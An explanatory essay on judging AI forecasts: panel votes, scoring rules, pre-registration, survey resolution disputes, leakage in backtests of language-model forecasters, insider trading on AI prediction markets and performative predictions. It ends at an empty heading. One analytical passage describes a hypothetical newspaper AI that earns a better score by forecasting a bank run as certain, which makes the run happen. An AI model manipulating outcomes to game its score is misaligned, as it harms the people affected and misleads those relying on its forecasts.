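### A panel vote on AGI

In spring 2026, LEAP, FRI's panel of AI experts, asked its members how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

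The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' two medians together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not even odds, because the 2050 date assumes that the vote happens.

A future vote is a better target than another team's current forecast, because the voters will see what AI can do by then. A vote also gives an answer when the definition leaves room for argument, as this one does. A footnote in the same post sets a stricter standard of top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. But panellists have to forecast both AI progress and their colleagues' opinion of it. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2040.

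The forecasters also help decide the outcome. Suppose a panellist gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and the panel votes that year on whether it has arrived. The panellist's Brier score is 0.09 if the panel votes No and 0.49 if it votes Yes, and lower is better, so they have a reason to vote No even if they think AGI exists. One vote rarely matters on a panel of hundreds, but everyone who forecast a late date has the same reason. Even a panellist who doesn't care about the score may be reluctant to admit that the milestone came early. FRI could avoid this conflict by having people who made no forecasts do the voting. FRI would also have to keep a panel going for decades, but its current plans run only through 2028.

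### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI's report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

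A predicted vote share differs from a probability because two experts can predict the same share while disagreeing about how likely each outcome is. One expert might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to be unanimous either way. Both should answer 23%, but only the second thinks a majority might call progress rapid.

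Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, written in December 2025 by titotal, another writer on the forum, showed that the answers could differ considerably from the experts' beliefs. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%, which is the best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the expert's 23%.

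Reversing this calculation can't correct the published figure, because experts had different expectations of the panel and some misunderstood the question. A footnote in FRI's own report described the question as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, so others probably made the same mistake.

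FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but it defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so a question about progress alone would have no outcome to score, whereas FRI can count votes. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and co-wrote the reciprocal scoring paper, argued that even an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can provide useful information, because that expert may still predict the rest of the panel accurately. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

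The critic accepted the rest of the report but wanted LEAP to ask experts directly how likely they think each scenario is. LEAP could then add questions that it can score, such as which scenario the panel will choose most often, or what share of the panel will choose "rapid" if the expert later judges that progress was rapid. The direct question would have no score to encourage honest answers, but it would tell readers what the experts believe about AI, which is what most readers thought the 23% showed.

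## Pre-registration, question choice and resolution rules

FRI made an honest mistake with the vote-share question, but forecasters can also gain by deciding afterwards what a forecast meant, which forecasts count and which questions to leave out. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it applies only to the forecasts and outcomes that somebody chooses to score.

### Citing the hits

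If someone publishes 20 predictions, each with an independent 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The forecaster therefore has an 88% chance of at least one hit and a 61% chance of at least two. Each hit looks impressive on its own, and a reader who sees only the hits can't tell this forecaster from one with real knowledge. The reader needs all 20 predictions to see that the number of hits is about what luck would produce.

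Forecasters can get the same effect by repeating one prediction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection by Jessica Taylor, quotes Elon Musk predicting in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Anyone who renews such a forecast every year will eventually be right if the event happens.

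People who collect predictions can also introduce bias. Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI, but Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. The collection is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

Skipping questions is a less obvious form of selection. All questions in the AI Digest survey were optional. Of its 421 respondents, 380 forecast the result on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, but only 317 forecast AI companies' revenue, and 111 gave a usable 80% range for revenue. If people skipped questions they found hard, the remaining answers make the group look more knowledgeable than it was.

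Leaving names off a leaderboard can have a similar effect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff who agreed to share their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Letting people opt in to being named is harmless if they decide when submitting their forecasts, but misleading if they can wait to see how they did.

### Predictions that are hard to fail

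Vague predictions are hard to get wrong. The editors of the State of AI Report, a yearly review, grade their own predictions. They forecast that leading AI companies would make "meaningful changes" to their data collection once court cases began reaching trial, and counted this as a hit, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid content deals. But a company can pay a settlement without changing how it collects data, so a stricter grader might have called it a miss. Their prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off was easier to grade. Investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, and the editors recorded a miss.

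Vagueness can also hurt a forecaster. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Counting lines at a single AI company might have led to a different verdict. By contrast, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is 0.36.

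Even when every prediction is specific, the overall score depends on how the grader combines them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure combines the predictions within each category first. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative.

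The choice of method changes the forecast by about a year. On a simple extrapolation, a pace of 65% would bring superintelligence in mid-2029, and a pace of 84% would bring it in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project published both results and chose the one less favourable to its scenario. But readers would not have to trust its judgement if it had fixed the method in April 2025.

### The forecaster's dilemma

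Journalists and readers often look back after a dramatic event to see who predicted it. This rewards people who always predict drama. Suppose 100 questions each ask about a possible AI breakthrough with a 10% chance of happening, and ten of the breakthroughs happen. One forecaster said 10% every time, and another said 90%. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Questions scored | Forecaster who said 10% | Forecaster who said 90% |
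|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Only the ten breakthroughs | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If only questions that resolve Yes are scored, forecasters get their best score by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. The same is true when a platform ranks forecasters only on milestones that have already been reached.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same problem with numerical forecasts. In its simulation, each outcome was the sum of a part that an informed forecaster knew and a part that nobody could predict. A second forecaster always added 2.5 to the informed forecast. The second forecaster's mean squared error was about ten times the informed forecaster's over all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

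The dilemma can expose forecasters to criminal prosecution as well as damage their reputation. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave, as a calibration chart does, instead of by what happened. In the paper's example, this grouping would show that only a tenth of the events forecast at 90% took place. An organiser who cares most about extreme events can also write questions about them in advance, such as whether a benchmark score will pass 90%, and score the answers whatever happens.

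A bold forecaster can still do better than a cautious one when every question is scored. Suppose one person gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2025 and again in 2026, and another gave it 5% both times. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as a solution, the first person has the better average Brier score, 0.26 against 0.45.

### What to fix in advance

Pre-registration means fixing the forecasts, questions, resolution rules and scoring method in public before anyone knows the outcomes. It has to settle at least seven things:

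1. The question set: every question that will count, in its exact wording.
2. The deadlines: when forecasts close, and the date by which the event has to happen.
3. The resolution source: whose measurement decides the outcome, on which version of a benchmark, and how many attempts the AI gets.
4. The fallback rule: what happens if the source disappears, the benchmark changes or a company drops the category in question.
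5. Missing answers: for instance, the scorer might replace each one with the median forecast.
6. The scoring formula, including how to combine questions and how much weight to give linked ones.
7. The benchmark forecast to beat, such as an extrapolated trend or the past rate of Yes on similar questions.

Voiding the question is the easiest fallback, but it distorts forecasts if a question is more likely to be voided under one outcome than the other. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and the organiser voids the question in half of the cases where it happens. Out of every 100 cases, 80 are then scored and the event happens in 20 of those, so forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting 25% instead of 40%.

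Mistaken resolutions also affect what forecasters should report. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolves the questions. With a 5% error rate, a forecaster who is certain the answer is Yes should report 95%.

### Resolution trouble in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey had public questions with written resolution criteria, but its organisers still had to make many decisions after it opened.

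The organisers accepted forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The 275 people who forecast after the announcement therefore knew much more than the 138 who forecast before it, so the organisers also ranked the two groups separately.

Some of the starting figures were out of date. Epoch AI notes that the organisers updated their reference scores several weeks after launch. In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), Binksmith, Dean and Lifland acknowledge that they told respondents the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 35%, unaware that US government testers had already measured 45%. The revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August. Epoch AI estimates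 that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the first figure and $19.2 billion from the second.

On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the organisers used Epoch AI's tests to resolve the question. Epoch AI's scores are often lower, and its highest for o3 was about 18.7%.

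The RE-Bench question asked for the best average score on the original seven tasks, but the organisers resolved it at 1.13 using a model tested on only five. The tasks have different maximum scores, from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven but between 1.54 and 2.03 on five, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that two newer models might have scored higher if tested, so 1.13 may not have been the best achievable score.

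OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, changed while the question about it was open. XLANG, the research group that made it, fixed more than 300 issues and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. There was no simple way to convert scores between the two versions. In a comparison by one trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money market on the same question, one AI system's score rose from at most 28% on the old version to about 36% on the new one, while another's fell from 36% to about 31%.

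Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who was in charge of resolving the survey, wrote on Manifold that the question should resolve on the original version, using an estimate if necessary. By the end, traders understood that scores on the new version counted. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It also changed which traders should win, because it moved the result from Manifold's 60–70% range to the 70–80% range, which paid out.

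OpenAI's new risk framework, published in April 2025, dropped the persuasion category, which voided the question on it. The framework also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with a narrower one for biological and chemical capabilities. In May the organisers said they would be unable to resolve the question about the original category, but the final results list it as a Yes.

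Because of that decision, the median forecasts on OpenAI's risk ratings did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Their average Brier score was 0.26, and would have been 0.14 without the question. Either decision is defensible, since the new category resembles the old one but isn't the same. A fallback rule on whether a successor category counts could have settled the matter in advance.

Lifland also chose the scoring method and took part as a forecaster, but agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. This removed the chance to gain a public reputation from decisions that favoured Lifland's own forecasts. It would have been safer still to publish the scoring method before the survey opened and have someone who made no forecasts resolve the questions.

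### Proving when someone made a forecast

Other people need to be able to check that a forecast came before the outcome. The simplest way is to post it on a public platform that records the time and keeps every later edit. But some forecasters have good reason to wait before publishing. A rival might copy a contest entry, for instance, or an employee's forecast might reveal unpublished results. They can use a cryptographic commitment instead:

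1. The forecaster writes the forecast in a file and adds a long random string.
2. They run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a short code.
3. They publish the code somewhere that gives it a reliable date.
4. After the outcome, they publish the file, and anyone can check that it produces the same code.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same SHA-256 code, so the forecaster can't swap in another forecast later. The random string keeps the forecast secret, because without it someone could calculate the code for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

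A commitment proves when someone made a forecast, but not how many others they made. Someone who wants to appear to have predicted a milestone's year can publish ten commitments, each to a different year, and later open only the right one. A public register can prevent this by listing every commitment under the forecaster's name and counting any left unopened as failures. It would also have to stop forecasters from registering under several names.

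OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to register forecasts of a model's capabilities. Before GPT-4 finished training, researchers predicted its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The graph OpenAI published covers one group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other five predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

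OpenAI released these predictions together with the results, so outsiders had to trust the company about when it made them and whether it had made others. Publishing a hash of the predictions before training finished would have let outsiders verify the timing. The company said it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before training future large models.

Two forecasts that AI companies made in 2025 were public in advance but much less precise, and neither included a probability. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof went far beyond that, but the forecast still counts as a hit because it only set a minimum. Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is close, but the forecast included no test of whether AI has reached that level.

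### Who chooses the questions

Forecasters who write their own questions can choose ones they already know the answer to. Letting the scorer choose is safer, ideally by drawing a random sample from a long list. Suppose forecasters answer 200 questions, and the scorer then uses the numbers from a public lottery on a pre-announced date to select 20 to resolve and score. Every question has the same 10% chance of counting, so honest answers still give the best expected score. The lottery also prevents forecasters from concentrating on the questions that will count and the scorer from picking questions that favour a particular forecaster.

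Sampling also lets the organiser resolve 20 questions carefully rather than rush through 200, but it makes the scores less precise. If a forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across the questions, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is large compared with the usual differences between good forecasters. The organiser should therefore score more questions if they have the resources.

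A random sample of questions tends to repeat any imbalance in the pool it comes from. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's pool came from a single database of armed conflicts, and only 259 concerned science and technology. Someone could do well on a random sample of these while knowing very little about AI. An organiser who wants to test AI forecasts should therefore set a quota for each topic before drawing the sample.

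### Testing AI systems on past questions

People who build AI forecasters often test them on questions that have already resolved. In such a backtest, the system is supposed to forecast what happened after some past date using only information from before it. The developer gets a score immediately instead of waiting months, but the system may have access to the answers.

One way is through its training data. Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff date, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o normally gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

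Search engines can also reveal the answers, even when set to show only older pages, because websites update pages without changing the date. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a system forecasting in July 2024 whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. A search for analysis of Google's stock could return an article that states the outcome. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they checked 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks, nine of which their automatic detector had missed.

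Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves have the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only resolved questions, and one of them asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a Yes could not have been confirmed yet, and the answer must be No. Paleka and colleagues found that this problem affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by including only questions for which they could already have confirmed every possible answer.

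Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using such clues.

Partial leakage can greatly improve a Brier score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The error is then (1 − w) times the honest error, and the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest score. If the honest forecast was 40% for something that happened, the Brier score is 0.36. Moving halfway to the outcome makes the forecast 70% and lowers the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

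The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on those that resolved after it, but Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier, which the usual check would treat as a sign of leakage. A model has more relevant knowledge about events close to its cutoff, so its forecasts are worse for later events even if nothing has leaked.

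Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate leakage from this effect, however many questions the tester uses. One solution is to add a second model whose cutoff comes before all the test questions. Suppose the first model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions after it, while the second model's is 0.16 and 0.19 on the same two sets. Leakage can't explain the second model's increase of 0.03, so the tester attributes the other 0.05 of the first model's 0.08 increase to leakage and adjusts its earlier score from 0.12 to 0.17.

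This assumes that both models' honest forecasts would get worse at the same rate. If the second model is too weak for recent knowledge to help it much, the method will overestimate leakage. A tester who knows the exact cutoff can instead look for a sudden jump in errors at that date, since honest performance should change gradually. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current leading models. Five other models looked suspicious under the usual check, but they found no significant leakage in those models at the cutoffs they tested. They conclude that backtests are still useful if the tester has a reliable comparison of this kind.

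Repeated tuning on past questions can inflate scores even without leakage. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good versions of a system on the same questions, and luck shifts each version's average Brier score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best-scoring version will look about 0.022 better than it really is. Paleka and colleagues describe how this can favour overconfident versions. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on the 2024 election, so a version that treated one candidate's victory as certain had a good chance of beating every careful version. Paleka and colleagues suggest backtests that start from several dates, so that no single event decides the result.

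In a forward-looking test, outcomes can't leak into the system because they don't exist yet. The developer fixes the model, instructions and search tools, and submits forecasts before the questions resolve. Developers who enter several versions should name the main one in advance. The main disadvantage is the wait, since a newer model may have replaced the system by the time its one-year forecasts resolve. Paleka and colleagues therefore accept backtests for quick comparisons during development, but recommend forward-looking tests for the finished system and for any claim about how well it forecasts.

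## Forecasters who have outside stakes, inside information or control over the outcome

Pre-registration stops forecasters from changing their forecasts after the outcome is known, but they can still register forecasts they don't believe. Some also know the outcome in advance from their jobs, or can bring it about themselves.

### How an outside stake bends a report

Suppose a forecaster loses k dollars for each point of Brier score and gains b dollars for each unit of published probability, so that raising the forecast from 0% to 100% would bring in b dollars. The gain might come from publicity, donations or a higher share price. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected payoff is

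bp − k[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

Its slope in p is b − 2k(p − q), which is zero when

p = q + b/(2k).

With k = $100 and b = $20, the best report is 10 percentage points above the true belief. Someone who believes the probability is 30% reports 40%, which gains an extra $2 and loses $1 in expected score. For someone who gains from making AI progress look slow, b is negative and the best report is below the true belief.

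The shift is the same for every belief, so it distorts small probabilities the most proportionally. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 2% chance would report 12%. Under a log score worth $100 per unit, the same forecaster would report about 2.5%, because the log score's expected penalty for an error of a given size grows as the true probability approaches 0% or 100%.

The organiser can shrink the shift by raising k. If k is $1,000 per unit of Brier score, a stake of $20 per unit of probability moves the report by only 1 percentage point. But if a forecaster stood to gain $1 million per unit of probability, perhaps through investment in their company, the organiser would need to raise k to $50 million to keep the shift that small.

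Organisers can also hide individual forecasts and publish only the average. With 50 forecasters, changing one forecast moves the average by only a fiftieth as much, so the $20 stake shrinks to 40 cents and the shift falls to 0.2 points. This fails if all 50 have the same stake and agree to exaggerate together, which brings the shift back to 10 points. It also fails if forecasters can give journalists a different number from the one they submitted.

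If readers who know about the stake subtracted 10 percentage points from every probability the forecaster reports, they would read an honest 30% as 20%. Even forecasters who would rather be honest would then have to exaggerate, reporting 40% to convey 30%.

If an employee's shares in an AI company will rise sharply when a milestone arrives, the employee gets that money whatever they forecast. The shares change which forecast is best for the employee only if an extra dollar would mean less to them once they are rich. In that case, the employee does best to report a lower probability than they believe, as with payments that lose value once a milestone arrives.

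### Evidence from professional forecasters

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models firms that pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they attract by being right. In the model, even forecasters with identical information give different forecasts, because being right attracts more attention when few other forecasters are right. The paper tests this on 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so most could have improved their accuracy by copying it, but many regularly gave forecasts far from it. Independent forecasting firms, which gain the most from publicity, deviated from it more than banks and industrial companies did.

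*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) used *Business Week*'s annual survey, which named its forecasters. As they became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from everyone else's and became less accurate. Stark (1997) repeated the test on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps individual forecasts anonymous, and didn't find this pattern. The contrast suggests that forecasters take bolder positions when their names are attached, but it isn't conclusive, because the surveys differed in other ways and nobody assigned forecasters to them at random.

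Concern for reputation can also make forecasters too cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that if readers take forecasts at face value, someone who wants to look well informed does best to move their forecast towards what everyone already expected. In a winner-take-all contest, they do best to exaggerate how far they differ from that expectation. So knowing that an AI forecaster cares about their reputation isn't enough to tell whether their forecasts are too cautious or too extreme.

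Stock analysts also have conflicts of interest. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare analysts' earnings forecasts, which they consider prone to such conflicts, with the prices of bets on the same earnings. According to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the markets were right 78% of the time on the day before an announcement, compared with 62% for analysts. Conflicts of interest may explain only part of this gap, because analysts update their forecasts infrequently while market prices reflect the latest news.

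### Betting on AI with inside information

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Many of these markets are about AI companies, whose employees may already know the outcome.

In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. A Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, describes other suspicious bets on the company. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, based on factors such as account age and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information reports that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI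 would release a new model by 13 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. None of this proves that the account holders worked at OpenAI, since outsiders also guess launch dates and copy each other's bets.

The largest case involving an AI company concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. The US Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used confidential data on what people searched for to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, and that he made about $1.2 million. According to Fortune (2026), he bet against one name that the market gave about an 85% chance and on another that it gave almost no chance.

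Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for informed trading across Polymarket. They found more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years, with a win rate of nearly 70% and an estimated profit of $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, notes that profitability was one of Mitts and Ofir's criteria for flagging a bet, which would raise the win rate even without insiders. But in a statistical test, the rate was also more than 60 standard deviations above chance. Nechepurenko adds that the documented cases typically involve questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, where knowing the timing is most valuable. Many AI forecasting questions have this form.

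An insider's profits can also be a misleading track record. A comparative test would correctly pick the insider as the better-informed forecaster of launch dates, but access to a company's calendar is not evidence of skill at forecasting AGI.

### Do insiders improve the price?

The case for letting insiders trade is that their bets reveal what they know. If an employee's purchases raise the price of a launch from 20 to 90 cents and the launch happens, the market's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.01. *City AM* describes a study of 1.7 million accounts which concluded that an informed minority, rather than the crowd, makes these markets accurate. According to crypto.news, the study also flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders, which opened shortly before an event and stopped trading after it. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but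 on too few events to explain most of the markets' accuracy.

Insiders also have a reason to reveal as little as possible, because they profit only while the price is wrong. If insiders placed the browser bets, those bets gave the public at most 40 hours' notice.

The case against insiders is that they drive other traders away. Nechepurenko cites a model by Glosten and Milgrom in which a market maker posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and widens the gap between them to cover losses to informed traders. Suppose the market maker gives a launch a 50% chance. One customer in five is an insider who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. A purchase then raises the probability of a launch to 60%, and a sale lowers it to 40%, so the market maker has to charge 60 cents for a share and pay only 40 cents for one. An outsider whose research points to 57% can't profit at either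 price, so they don't trade and the market price doesn't reflect their research.

Losing an outside trader matters little for a question about a launch due this week, because an employee knows far more. Outsiders' research is worth more for a question about 2035, which employees know much less about. Insider trading would do the most harm if scandals over launch dates also put people off trading on long-range questions.

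Large traders can distort prices even without inside information. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for these markets' accuracy comes from markets that strictly limit individual positions, and that traders with enough money or motivation may keep a price away from what the evidence supports for some time. A forecaster with a following can also distort prices by publishing a forecast. Suppose they own 1,000 Yes shares, and every 10 points they add to their forecast raises the price by 1 cent. Adding 100 points would then raise the value of their shares by $100, and with k = $100, their most profitable report is 50 points above their belief.

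### Company rules and the law

Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (March 2026) reported that few of the more than 100 firms its reporters contacted had explicit rules on bets on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having updated its policy to ban employees from using confidential information on these markets.

The companies that run these markets also enforce their own rules. Kalshi, a US rival of Polymarket, suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades on his employer's videos, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026.

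In October 2026 a federal court in New York let the first American criminal case over insider trading on prediction markets go ahead. The defendant is a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court held that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, but did not decide whether these bets count as "swaps", a type of contract the law regulates.

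The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a rule on 23 November about the data that prediction markets must report. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* says the requirements will take effect in stages, starting 60 days after official publication. *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the commission has also sent the White House a broader rule on how it will oversee these markets.

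The law professor Jonathan Macey (2026) would let people with lawfully obtained information trade, but stop exchanges from listing narrow questions whose outcomes participants can control. That rule would probably exclude many AI markets, including those on when a particular company will release its next model. It would be less likely to exclude questions about the best score on an independently run benchmark.

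### When forecasters control the outcome

AI companies decide when to release models and which test results to publish. Suppose a product manager believes that a model has a 60% chance of coming out by 30 June, and loses $100 per point of Brier score. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of $24. If the manager instead reports 100% and makes sure the model launches on time, the penalty is zero, so forcing the launch is worthwhile if it costs the manager less than $24.

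Raising k protects against outside stakes but makes this problem worse. At $10,000 per point, the manager would gain $2,400 by forcing the launch. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model that includes audits.

Control over test results can be harder to spot than control over a launch. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. They also cite research showing that developers often test their models with nonstandard prompts, and that outside testers often get much lower scores. If a question resolves on a company's own figure, the company's employees can forecast a high score and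 then help choose the test that produces one. Organisers can prevent this by naming an independent tester and a publicly available model in the resolution rules.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasters can influence events without controlling them. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computing power became a target for the chip industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies that fell behind the predicted pace expected to lose to those that kept up.

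Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse forecasts of this kind. They write f(p) for the chance of the event once the forecaster has published p. A forecast is honest if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. The chance of a run is

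f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table shows what happens after different forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three different forecasts would be honest, but the forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one nearly certain. The expected Brier score is still (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where p is the forecast and f is the true chance of a run, but here the forecaster can reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

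Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen with any strictly proper rule, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. They prove that this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes, including any timeline forecast that divides its probability among several dates.

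### Warnings that prevent the disaster

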